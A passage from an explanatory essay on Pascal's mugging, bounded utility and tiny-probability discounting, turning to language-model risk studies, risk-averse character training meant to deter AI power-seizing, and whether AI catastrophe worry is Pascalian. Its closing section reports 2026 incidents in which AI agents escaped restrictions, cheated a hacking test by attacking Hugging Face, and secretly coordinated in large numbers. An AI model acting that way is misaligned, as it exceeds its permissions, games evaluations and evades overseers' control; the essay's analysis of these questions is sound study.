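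Bostrom's Pascal gave the mugger one chance in 10 quadrillion of keeping his promise, so he can refuse if his utility never exceeds that of 10 quadrillion happy days, or about 27 trillion years. A limit like that on the value of one person's life seems harmless. But the same number of days would make up about 340 billion lives of 80 years each, and it is much harder to believe that further lives would add nothing. An upper limit also only helps against promises. Resisting threats requires a lower limit, and Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, are especially doubtful about that, because an extra year of misery doesn't seem any less bad when many others have come before it.

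Another reason to accept bounded utility, unrelated to muggers, comes from the axioms used to justify expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences obey four axioms acts as if maximising expected utility. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, notes that these axioms imply a bounded utility function. One of them, Continuity, requires that if a ticket is better than 100 dollars and 100 dollars is better than nothing, some small enough chance of the ticket is worse than the 100 dollars. With unbounded utility, a St. Petersburg ticket violates this axiom because any chance of it has infinite expected utility. So people who justify expected utility by these axioms are committed to a cap, although the axioms don't specify where it should be.

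Adding up everyone's wellbeing and then capping the total has another serious problem. Kosonen shows that it sometimes leads to choosing options that are better for no one and worse for some. Suppose a billion people can either each have 10 happy years for certain or all share one coin toss that gives each of them 21 years or none. The toss gives each person 10.5 years on average. But if the total can never count for more than 10 billion years, winning the toss counts for no more than the certain option, so the certain option ranks higher. That option is worse for every one of them if they judge their own prospects by the average number of years.

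### Muggings near the limit

A cap doesn't have to be a sudden cut-off. One smooth version gives N units of good a utility of

B × (1 − e^(−N/B)).

The first few units count almost in full, and the total then levels off towards B.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia where life is extremely good and, according to its historians, always has been. The historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that a past generation forged the records to hide a horrible history. The citizens can either do something that helps everyone alive if the records are genuine, or something that helps just a few people, and only if the theory is true.

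Suppose the good in the recorded past amounts to 50 times B. Each further unit then counts for e^(−50), or about 2 × 10^(−22), so giving one unit to each of a billion people adds roughly 2 × 10^(−13) to the expected utility. Suppose also that the conspiracy theory has one chance in a trillion of being true, and that if it is true, the real total is near zero and a further unit counts almost in full. Giving one unit to a single person in that case adds about 10^(−12) to the expected utility. That is about five times as much, so the citizens should bet on the conspiracy theory. A mugger in this utopia could therefore succeed with an unlikely story about the past, without invoking magic or enormous numbers.

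The same thing happens near a floor. If the world contained enough suffering, even in a distant galaxy or the remote past, another billion victims would count for almost nothing, and people would have to base their decisions on unlikely theories in which that suffering wasn't real. Wilkinson develops this point from Derek Parfit's "Egyptology Objection", according to which the right choice today could depend on how people lived in ancient Egypt.

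Beckstead and Thomas also object to how a cap handles ordinary odds. In their example, 10^10 happy years come very close to the ceiling, and a coin toss decides between happiness and misery:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First option | 10^10 years of happiness | 1 hour of misery |
| Second option | 10^80 years of happiness | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

Under the cap, one extra second of happiness is worth more than raising an even chance of 10^10 years of happiness to an even chance of 10^80 years. With a floor on utility, a person would accept an even chance of 10^80 years of misery instead of 10^10 to gain one second of happiness. Nobody should want a protection against threats that works by making the victim this indifferent to their size.

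### Ignoring tiny probabilities

In a 1714 letter, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed a solution to the St. Petersburg problem, which he had invented. He wrote that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and assumed to be zero". The philosopher Bradley Monton defended this idea in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) and named it Nicolausian discounting. He argued that in cases like the St. Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging, people who maximise expected utility will very probably end up needlessly "poor and on death's door".

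To ignore tiny probabilities, a person chooses a threshold, such as one in a million, sets every smaller probability to zero, and then maximises expected utility as usual. If the mugger's chance of delivering is below the threshold, the size of his promise makes no difference. Unlike a cap on utility, this rule lets ten billion deaths count ten thousand times as much as a million, provided they are likely enough to meet the threshold.

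The threshold is arbitrary. Worse, it lets someone dismiss a risk by dividing it into negligible moments, as Hiller and Hasan's mugger tried to do. If an hour's drive carries a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash, the chance in any given second is about one in 3.6 billion. With a threshold of one in a billion, a driver who considers the journey second by second would ignore the danger.

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that any theory that ignores improbable states must depend on how a person divides up the possibilities. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a person who ignores tiny probabilities could end up ignoring even a good outcome with a probability of one half. Ten happy years, for example, could go in countless slightly different ways, each extremely unlikely, so the person could ignore them all.

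Risks can be divided among people too. If each of a hundred million people has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing some disaster, they may all ignore their own chance, even though together they have about a one-in-ten chance of preventing it. Kosonen discusses such conflicts between what each person should do and what the group should do.

Beckstead and Thomas try to repair the rule with what they call tail discounting. A person ranks outcomes from worst to best instead of considering each one separately. She ignores the worst outcomes, up to a total probability of, say, one in a million, and the best outcomes up to the same limit, except to break ties. Dividing the crash into deaths at different seconds no longer lets her ignore it, because those deaths are about equally bad, so they sit together in the ranking and their probabilities add up. The mugger's threat still falls in the tail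 if the chance of anything at least that bad is below one in a million.

This is a real improvement, but the threshold is just as strange. A chance just below the threshold of creating 10^80 lives would be no better than a chance just above it of creating one. For harms, a person would have to prefer a slightly smaller chance of a vast catastrophe to a slightly larger chance of a minor injury if the threshold lay between them. Making the threshold vague might soften this. Under Tarsney's stochastic dominance rule, the threshold at least comes from a person's uncertainty about the rest of the universe, so nobody has to pick a number.

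Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for deciding which small probabilities to ignore, including tail discounting, leads either to verdicts as fanatical as those it was meant to prevent or to circular preferences. Letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't help, according to Cibinel, because one of the two problems returns.

Kosonen adds that people who discount tiny probabilities can be caught in a money pump, a series of trades that each look worthwhile but together leave them worse off whatever happens. Suppose a woman ignores probabilities below 1 per cent. She has a one in four chance of reaching the second stage of a lottery, where her ticket gives her a 2 per cent chance of winning 1,000 dollars.

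1. Her overall chance of winning is 0.5 per cent, so she thinks her ticket is worthless. She pays a dollar to swap it for one that pays 10 dollars if she reaches the second stage, which is worth 2.50 dollars on average.
2. If she does reach the second stage, her old ticket has a 2 per cent chance of winning. She no longer ignores this, and values the ticket at 20 dollars. She pays another dollar to swap back.

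She now has the ticket she started with and two dollars less. If she never reaches the second stage, she has lost one dollar for nothing. She could avoid this by deciding in advance to keep the 10-dollar ticket, but she would then have to refuse a swap that looks like a clear improvement when it is offered. Kosonen considers several responses like this and calls this kind of money pump "a difficult challenge" for discounting.

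### The devil's offer

Beckstead and Thomas argue that these drawbacks are not unique to the two proposals. In their example, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives her ten years with a probability of 99.9 per cent. She accepts, and he keeps making similar offers. Each one multiplies the number of years by ten and lowers the probability by 0.1 per cent of its current value.

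| Trades | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10^693 | about one in two |
| 6,905 | 10^6,905 | about one in 1,000 |
| 23,014 | 10^23,014 | about one in ten billion |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than one in 10^21 |

Every trade looks like an excellent deal. After 23,014 of them, she has exchanged a certain year of life for one chance in ten billion, and will almost certainly die that night. She has three ways to avoid calling this a mistake in her reasoning or to explain where the mistake was:

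- She can accept fanaticism, the view that for any sure good, and any probability however tiny, a large enough prize at that probability is better. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness.
- She can reject one of the trades, and say that no prize, however large, would make up for that slight loss of probability. They call this timidity.
- She can give up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Each ticket would be better than the one before, but the last would not be better than the first.

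The devil could make each trade lower the probability by a thousandth of a per cent or less, so a timid person has to refuse some trade no matter how small the reductions are.

Both proposed rules are timid, but they stop the woman's trades at very different points. With the smooth cap described above and a ceiling of 10 billion years, she makes eleven trades and stops with a 98.9 per cent chance of 100 billion years. If she instead ignores probabilities below one in a million, she makes 13,808 trades before refusing one, which leaves her only about one chance in a million of surviving the night. Discounting avoids fanaticism, but it still allows reckless gambles on probabilities just above the threshold.

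For threats, the trades run the other way. Someone starts with a one-in-ten-billion chance of suffering for 10^23,014 years. Each trade looks sensible, since it cuts the suffering to a tenth and makes it only very slightly more likely. But after the last trade, she faces one year of suffering for certain. She is then in the same position as a victim who accepts a definite loss to escape an incredible threat.

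Beckstead and Thomas use a raffle to challenge the idea that it is reasonable to refuse a trade when the prize is already enormous. The raffle starts with a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives. In the next version, a winning ticket saves 10,000 lives, except that in 1 per cent of wins a fault occurs and it saves only 999. The version after that saves 100,000, or 998 if the fault occurs, and so on. Each change makes the likely prize ten times larger and saves one fewer life after a fault. After 1,000 changes, there is a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10^1,003 lives, and a fault means that nobody is saved. A timid person has to reject the final raffle in some case like this, even though every change seemed clearly good.

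Giving up transitivity has its own problem. Someone who prefers each new ticket to the last, but prefers the original year to the final ticket, can keep cycling through the same swaps, paying a little each time. Beckstead and Thomas don't favour this answer, though they think it is reasonable to become more confident in it given the problems with the other two answers.

### The case for fanaticism

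Wilkinson accepts fanaticism. In his central example, a donor can spend 2,000 dollars on bed nets, which will certainly save one life, or on research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that may be common in the far future. There is a minute chance, perhaps one in 10^100, that the research will succeed only because of this donation and lead to infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson's own intuition is that the donor should buy the bed nets, but he thinks the arguments against that answer are stronger.

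He offers several reasons to distrust the intuition. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with one chance in 100 of being a false match as on evidence with one chance in a million. In another, many patients considered an operation with a 1 per cent risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. These studies show that people handle small probabilities badly, but the mistake in both was to treat quite different risks as the same. A 1 per cent chance is also far larger than any a mugger offers. The studies therefore give little support to the claim that ignoring one chance in 10^100 is also a mistake.

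His argument for fanaticism is that people who reject it must accept worse things, including refusing attractive trades and letting their choices depend on ancient Egypt. They must also either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or let absurdly small differences in probability matter. Bottomley and Williamson reply in *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (2024) that attitudes to risk can reasonably depend on the stakes. If so, someone can reasonably take a gamble for small stakes and refuse the same odds when the stakes are a thousand times larger.

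Another argument, which Kosonen sets out in detail, starts from the idea that events on a distant planet shouldn't affect a choice that can't affect them. Compare saving one life for certain with a 1 per cent chance of saving 101 lives. On a distant planet, some other process will produce no happy lives if the risky option pays off, which has a 1 per cent chance, and any number from 1 to 100 otherwise, each with a 0.99 per cent chance. The table gives the chances for the two places combined:

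| Total happy lives | Safe option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.99% |
| Each number from 2 to 100 | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| 101 | 0.99% | 1% |

The risky option stochastically dominates because it only moves a little probability from the worst total to the best. It is therefore better overall, and if the distant planet is irrelevant, it must also be better on its own. The same construction works for a chance of one in a quadrillion, given a long enough range of possible lives on the distant planet. The result is fanaticism, derived without assuming that people should maximise expected value.

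However, the philosopher Jeffrey Russell found that the two principles contradict each other once a gamble can have infinitely many outcomes. Kosonen explains Russell's example with two kinds of St. Petersburg ticket. The good kind saves 2, 4, 8 or more lives, and the bad kind saves one fewer in each case. A good ticket here and another on the distant planet should therefore be better than two bad ones. But suppose one series of tosses decides both good tickets, so that each saves the same number of lives, 2^n. A separate coin toss decides which bad ticket saves one life, and the other saves 2 × 2^n − 1. Each bad ticket still has the same odds of saving any given number of lives as before. Yet the bad pair always saves the same total as the good pair, so the good pair can't be better.

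At least one of these principles must be rejected, and dominance is very hard to give up. A fanatic could limit the claim that distant events are irrelevant to gambles with finitely many outcomes, which is all the original argument needs. Kosonen sees no independent reason for that restriction. Until somebody finds one, this argument for fanaticism is much weaker than it looks.

Anyone who accepts fanaticism in Pascal's mugging is also committed to it in Pascal's wager. If a tiny chance of a long enough finite life is better than any sure finite good, the same chance of an infinite life must be at least as good as the chance of the finite one. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that a fanatic will prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward. They imagine a future civilisation that is almost certain infinite value is impossible. If its citizens were fanatical, they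 would still spend nearly everything looking for infinite value and forgo a utopia they could have had.

Kosonen's dialogue *Pascal's Hell* shows how badly maximising expected utility could go. Satan offers Pascal a coin toss. Heads brings an unimaginable number of happy planets, and tails brings fifty years of excruciating pain for everyone on Earth. He will repeat the offer every fifty years for a billion years, but the chance that the coin will ever land heads is one in Graham's number, which is far larger than even 3^^^^3. Pascal accepts because the expected value is excellent. Over the 20 million tosses, his choice almost certainly produces a billion years of torture, even though a common defence of maximising expected utility is that it almost certainly does best over many trials.

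### Doubt about the decision rule

Someone who rejects fanaticism and caps utilities may still be vulnerable to the mugger, because doubt about the decision rule can undermine the cap, just as doubt about the prior undermines the leverage penalty. Suppose she gives one chance in a million to a theory on which utility is unbounded. If she averages the theories' verdicts, as she would with any other uncertainty, the mugger can make his threat large enough to outweigh the verdict of the theory she believes.

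Beckstead and Thomas prove a more careful version using a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. They assume that a person and every theory she considers possible each maximise some expected utility, and that she never goes against the theories when they all agree. Her utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs, with a positive weight on each, so if any of the theories is fanatical, she must be too.

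Someone unsure which moral theory is right can avoid fanaticism by following the theory she finds most likely, an approach called "My Favourite Theory" that Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defend. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) compares other methods. Averaging across theories lets an unlikely theory with extreme values take over. Trimming the most extreme verdicts before averaging partly prevents this, and using the median prevents it completely. But trimming is much the same as ignoring small probabilities, applied to theories instead of outcomes, and somebody still has to decide how much to trim.

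### How language models handle long shots

Yudkowsky's main worry was that a machine would pay the mugger. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler gamble by asking 28 language models for the most they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game. They ran each model 10 times at a setting that makes its answers nearly fixed and 30 times at one that allows more variety. At the first setting, 25 models gave a finite price, with a median of $20, and at the second, 26 did, with a median of $10.

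When the researchers stopped the game after 20 tosses, giving it an expected value of 21 dollars, 25 and 26 of the models respectively bid according to that expected value. People would be expected to pay less for the shortened game than for the full one, because it no longer offers the largest prizes. So although the prices for the full game look like human caution, a model that bids 10 dollars for it and 21 for a worse version has no consistent limit on risk or value. It seems to calculate the expected value when the sum is finite and give a plausible number when it isn't.

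Telling the models to imagine being human changed this only a little. Across 112 combinations of a model and a modified game, the number of human-like response patterns rose from 13 to 27, but 73 patterns stayed the same. A mugger's offer is finite, like the shortened game, so the low prices for the full game are not evidence that these models would refuse him.

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models are generally closer to maximising expected value. The researchers offered each model a 50 per cent chance of 20 tokens, which has an expected value of 10, and looked for the sure amount it treated as equivalent. In OpenAI's full-size models, that amount rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which counts as risk neutral on the paper's scale.

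Four leading models became more cautious as the average payoff grew from $10 to $10 million. Claude Opus 5 would give up about 5 per cent of the average payoff for certainty at the lowest stakes and about 15 per cent at the highest, while GPT-5.6 Sol rose from zero to about 8 per cent. All of these gambles had even odds, and the researchers say that very small chances of extreme outcomes still need testing.

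In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models to be risk-averse. They hoped that AI agents with bad goals would then prefer a modest payment for cooperating to a small chance of seizing far more. They wrote a short description of the desired character, for instance that money and computing power have steeply diminishing value for the agent. They then used 960 open-ended situations to train one copy of a model, without the description, to give answers similar to those of another copy that was shown it.

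They tried this on two Qwen and two Gemma models, and compared it with training on worked examples of gambles. When they changed the form of the questions, the best Qwen versions chose the desired option 90 and 95 per cent of the time, against 46 to 57 per cent for models trained on examples. On the Gemma models, the worked examples did as well or better. The larger Gemma model became too cautious, turning down favourable bets in every test designed to check for this. All four models also became more inclined to choose immediate rewards.

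One utility function for dollars, u(x) = −e^(−0.01x), values an even chance of gaining 100 dollars at about 38 dollars. No gain can raise utility above zero, so a promise of vast riches has little effect. But the function has no lower bound. Losing 500 dollars has a utility of about −148, and losing 10,000 dollars has a utility of about −2.7 × 10^43. An agent that followed this function exactly would pay more than 20 dollars to remove a 1 in 10^44 chance of losing 10,000 dollars. It would pay Yudkowsky's mugger, who makes threats, but not Bostrom's, who makes promises. Adding a lower bound would fix this, but the agent would then hardly care how much worse things became beyond some point.

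## Is concern about AI catastrophe a Pascal's wager?

Roko's basilisk threatens people to influence them. Far more people worry about a catastrophe that involves no threat, in which a very capable AI kills everyone or permanently takes control while pursuing some other goal. Critics often call this worry a Pascal's wager too.

### The charge

Two computer scientists make the charge in detail. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, imagine telling their readers that aliens have an 80 per cent chance of landing on Earth within ten years. Nobody would act on that number without asking for the evidence. They argue that a forecaster can defend a probability in only three ways, and that none of them works for human extinction caused by AI:

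- **Past cases.** An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. People have compared AI to animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither tells us whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.
- **Theory.** Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, which lets them estimate how often large ones happen. They use data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable model of AI.
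- **Judgment.** Without cases or a theory behind them, Narayanan and Kapoor say, probabilities are "feelings dressed up as numbers".

Someone can still multiply such a number by all the human lives that might ever exist. The result is so large that preventing extinction "should be everyone's top priority all the time". This reminds Narayanan and Kapoor of Pascal's wager, since the size of the stakes makes up for the lack of evidence. The same reasoning would apply to an alien invasion or any other catastrophe that someone can describe, and a government can't put all of them first.

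This version of the charge doesn't require the probability to be tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that even a 1 per cent risk to billions of lives would have drastic implications for policy, so they think it matters a great deal that nobody can support that estimate. They object to governments restricting people's freedom on the basis of a figure that they can't justify to the people affected.

Some people do argue the way the critics describe. Philosophy Now's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* takes from Pascal the lesson that "any probability of infinite losses will always outweigh any possible finite gains". It adds that a risk must first be plausible enough to consider, which might exclude the fear that the Large Hadron Collider will create a black hole that swallows the Earth. Any risk that passes this test counts as infinitely bad. But a powerful AI might also prevent an extinction,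 for example by stopping an engineered pandemic. If that is plausible too, building the AI and not building it both have an expected utility of minus infinity, and the rule can't rank them, which was also the problem with Martin's table of gods.

The charge also applies to people who think that preventing extinction matters astronomically more than anything else because septillions of people might live in the future. The small probability is the chance that so many people will ever exist. Some critics point out that a high risk of extinction this century weakens the argument by making a long future less likely, but a 50 per cent risk only halves the chance of a long future. People can also worry about AI without counting future people, because a 1 per cent chance of killing the 8 billion people alive now amounts to 80 million deaths on average.

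### Pinker and Alexander

The psychologist Steven Pinker came close to calling concern about AI catastrophe a Pascal's wager in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. According to *Enlightened Concerns of Tomorrow*, a critical response to the book, Pinker thought that people could set aside very improbable catastrophes partly because estimates of their risk vary by orders of magnitude. "You can't worry about everything," he wrote. The response argues that uncertainty about a risk is an extra reason for concern. That is right only if there is a real chance that the risk is high, since not knowing the exact probability of Sanjay's goblins is no reason to fear them.

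Pinker's dispute with the blogger Scott Alexander in autumn 2026 concerned other questions. Alexander challenged him to a public debate, and Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). The letter calls most of the doom scenarios "preposterous", beginning with the AI that uses human bodies as raw material for paperclips. Pinker also objects to treating intelligence as a quantity that can keep growing until it becomes omniscience. He argues that any real system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observing it and doing experiments.

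Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6. He sees no good reason to expect progress to stop just before AI reaches the human level, and says his argument needs nothing more complicated than this. But this alone doesn't show that AI threatens extinction, since a machine could be more intelligent than people and still do what they want.

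In November, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) attacked *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote in which an AI pretends to be safe and later exterminates humanity. Pinker noted that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at one in five to one in three. Pinker called such figures "moods with decimal points", as quoted in the satire *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026).

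This is much the same complaint as Narayanan and Kapoor's. One chance in five isn't a long shot, so the complaint isn't an objection to betting on long shots. If Alexander's figure is about right, the danger is an ordinary one on an enormous scale. If the figure only expresses a mood, the problem is a lack of evidence, and the comparison to Pascal's wager adds little.

### How large are the probabilities?

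The usual reply to the charge is that people who worry about AI catastrophe don't think its probability is tiny. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation, and over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

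Other groups have given very different answers. In Grace's 2023 survey, the median answer to a similar question was 5 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of around 50 per cent among an audience at Harvard who answered an adapted version of that question. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tournament in late 2022 in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with training and good records in forecasting, spent months trying to persuade each other. Leaders in AI safety and related fields answered another survey before a meeting in 2026.

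| Group | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 10% or more |
| 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
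| Audience at Harvard | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 40–60% |

Individuals' estimates differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures ranging from below 0.01 per cent (the AI pioneer Yann LeCun) to 99.9 per cent (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy).

Even the superforecasters' median, about one in 260, is nearly 40 trillion times the probability that Pascal assigns to the mugger's promise in Bostrom's thought experiment. People routinely guard against much smaller risks. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flying, and engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Even so, airlines use planes that can land with one engine out, and pilots practise for engine failure in simulators and plan for it before each take-off. Each precaution removes only part of an already small risk, but people don't regard taking it as a case of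 Pascal's mugging.

So one in a million is not too small to take seriously. But engineers base that figure on millions of flights, and nothing similar supports the estimates for AI. How people arrived at a probability may matter more than its size. If astronomers calculated from a well-tested model that a new telescope had a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving humanity, they could reasonably use that number in deciding whether to build it. A guess of one in a thousand deserves more suspicion. One sensible response is to reduce the estimates for AI, perhaps by a factor of ten or a hundred, and then treat the result like any other probability.

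The surveys show that most people's worry about AI doesn't depend on a one-in-a-sextillion chance, and that many people who understand the technology find the danger believable, though this doesn't establish that the risk is 5 or 10 per cent.

One problem is that the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, the researchers' combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. When the question was about fully automating every occupation, the forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. A machine that did every task better could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain except by the wording.

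The survey's respondents may also be unrepresentative. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, which makes it easier to believe that AI could end the world. They also cite criticism that researchers who didn't reply may have different views from those who did. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how the questions were framed. In an *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran the survey, Grace replies that people underestimate how robust the survey's methods are because of misunderstandings.

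Alexander answers a different suspicion, that AI companies exaggerate the danger to advertise their products. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, left Google in 2023 to warn about the technology. Dario Amodei was discussing the risk in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. This is good evidence that they are sincere, though they could still be wrong about the probability of catastrophe.

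Narayanan and Kapoor show why we can't use forecasters' past results to judge whether to trust their estimates of small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1 per cent, even for an event with one chance in a million. The second forecaster is wrong only about rare events, and each error barely affects his score. Under a common scoring rule, his average score is worse by something like 0.0001 per forecast, while scores typically vary by about 0.3. It would take around a hundred million forecasts to be confident of detecting the difference, or about a trillion under another rule.

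We therefore can't tell from a good record whether someone exaggerates small risks ten-thousandfold. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the first scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. Forecasters who are unsure have a reason to choose a number near the top of their range.

These are good reasons to distrust the high estimates, but they give little support to any particular low one. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader asked in the comments how they could be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended policies that do good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader thought that policies should also do good if the risk is high.

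Suppose a woman can't decide whether the chance of AI catastrophe is 5 per cent or one in a million, and gives each figure equal weight. Her average is about 2.5 per cent, which is still half the higher estimate. The equal weights are a guess, but so are any weights that would bring the average close to zero.

### One person's share

In the formula p × V > c, p is the difference that a person's action makes to the probability of catastrophe, so a high probability alone doesn't give anyone a reason to act. If nothing could change a 10 per cent risk, spending money to reduce it would be pointless.

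Suppose the risk of extinction is 5 per cent, and 10,000 people working together reduce it by a hundredth, to 4.95 per cent. That lowers the probability by 5 in 10,000, which saves 4 million of the world's 8 billion people on average. Divided equally, each worker's share is a reduction of 5 in 100 million, which saves 400 lives on average.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who advises a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, makes a similar calculation in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He writes that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, they will save over eight million lives on average. He says he is unsure how worried to be about AI, and that this is one reason he wants more people to think about it.

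Here is how one worker's share changes with the risk, if 10,000 people always reduce it by a hundredth:

| Risk of extinction | Lives saved on average by each worker |
|---|---|
| 10% | 800 |
| 5% | 400 |
| 3% | 240 |
| 0.38% | 30 |
| 0.01% | 0.8 |

None of these figures includes future generations. Wilkinson cites a cost of 3,710 dollars to save a child's life with bed nets, so saving 400 lives would cost about 1.5 million dollars. Few people can donate that much, so on these numbers a career in AI safety looks like a good choice. If the risk is 0.38 per cent, as the superforecasters estimate, the equivalent donation is about 113,000 dollars, and someone with a good salary might do more for others by giving money away. The decision depends heavily on the size of the risk, and the calculation is not especially Pascalian.

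The hundredth is the least certain number, because nobody has measured how much AI safety work reduces the risk, or shown that it does. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers explained why measuring this is difficult. Scientists can estimate the danger from asteroids, or the course of climate change, by assuming that nobody does anything about it. But AI companies have to make their systems controllable to sell them, so it isn't clear what doing nothing about AI would mean. Giving each researcher an equal share is also a simplification. If the first few researchers make the most important discoveries, the ten-thousandth will add much less than the average.

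Voting involves similar odds. A common estimate of the chance that one vote decides an election is k/n, where n is the number of voters and k is between 1 and 10, depending on how close the result is likely to be. With 100 million voters and k = 5, the chance is again 5 in 100 million. If victory for the better party is worth 100 dollars to each of 300 million people, a vote for it is worth 1,500 dollars to the country on average. In a country ten times larger, a vote is a tenth as likely to be decisive but affects ten times as many people, so the reason to vote is about as strong.

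Most people don't regard voting as a Pascal's mugging, which suggests that a small individual chance isn't enough to make something Pascalian. The comparison is imperfect, because voters together settle the election, whereas the 10,000 AI workers together have only one chance in 2,000 of making the difference between survival and extinction. That is still an ordinary probability, about the same as tossing eleven heads in a row. But unlike the chance of casting a decisive vote, it doesn't come from a well-understood model.

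Some people who accept that the danger is large still think that devoting a career to reducing it is Pascalian. One of them put an individual's chance of averting a catastrophe at no more than about 50 in a million, a thousand times higher than in the example above, and said that he wouldn't devote his life to a religion at those odds, even for an infinite reward. He had no such objection to voting, because it takes so little effort. Someone replied that people wouldn't call it Pascalian to enter a lottery with a 1 in 20,000 chance of winning if the tickets were cheap enough for the prize, and that people also fight in wars they are very unlikely to decide. The first person answered that soldiers often fight out of duty or loyalty, without calculating their chances of changing the outcome.

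The dispute is about how much of their lives people should devote to an outcome they will almost certainly not affect. Under tail discounting with a threshold of one in a million, each worker would ignore a 5 in 100 million chance of affecting the outcome. If all 10,000 did so, together they would give up an expected 4 million lives. Kosonen discusses this kind of conflict between individuals and groups. A person who dislikes long odds could split her time or money between AI and something more certain to help.

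### Real reasons on the other side

Anyone can invent a counter-threat to AI catastrophe, such as an AI that would be harmless if left alone but will kill everyone because people tried to make it safe. Without some reason to expect this, it has no more support than the god who punishes believers. Some precautions also have real arguments against them, and these need weighing.

One consideration is that slowing AI progress, as AI companies have suggested coordinating to do, would postpone the good that AI could do. If advanced AI would prevent 6 million deaths a year, a year's delay would mean 6 million more deaths. When we count only the 8 billion people alive now, that delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points (6 million divided by 8 billion).

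If a year's delay reduces the risk from 5 per cent to 4.95 per cent, it saves 4 million lives on average, and going ahead is better. If it reduces the risk to 4.5 per cent, it saves 40 million, and waiting is much better. Nobody knows which estimate is closer, but people can study how quickly AI is improving medicine and what safety researchers would do with another year. There is also no reason to expect the benefits and harms of delay to be equal.

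Both sides of this calculation assume that AI will become very powerful. Someone who doubts this should expect fewer cures as well as less danger, so the doubt may hardly change the comparison. Doubting the mugger's magic powers likewise lowered the probabilities of his threat and its counter-threat together.

Other drawbacks don't depend on powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor mention restrictions on releasing AI models openly, which would affect businesses and users even if there was never any danger of extinction. Some critics think talk of extinction distracts from discrimination, invasions of privacy and other present harms. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) accepts that AI is already doing harm and carries many real risks, but thinks a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made the situation worse.

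How much these considerations matter depends on the proposal. Testing a model for a few weeks before its release delays its benefits very little, while banning all development might delay them for decades. Delay could therefore be a strong objection to a ban but a weak one to testing. An invented counter-threat applies equally to both, because it is as easy to imagine an AI that punishes people for testing as one that punishes them for a ban.

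### The break-ins of 2026

For many years, the case for worrying about AI relied mainly on arguments about how future systems might behave, but in 2026 there was more evidence from existing systems. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes three incidents in which AI agents escaped their restrictions and took actions nobody had authorised. In the best known, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a test of their hacking abilities. The research organisation METR found that 1,200 agents, which were meant to work separately, had discovered a way to communicate, and that 700 of them cooperated in the attack.

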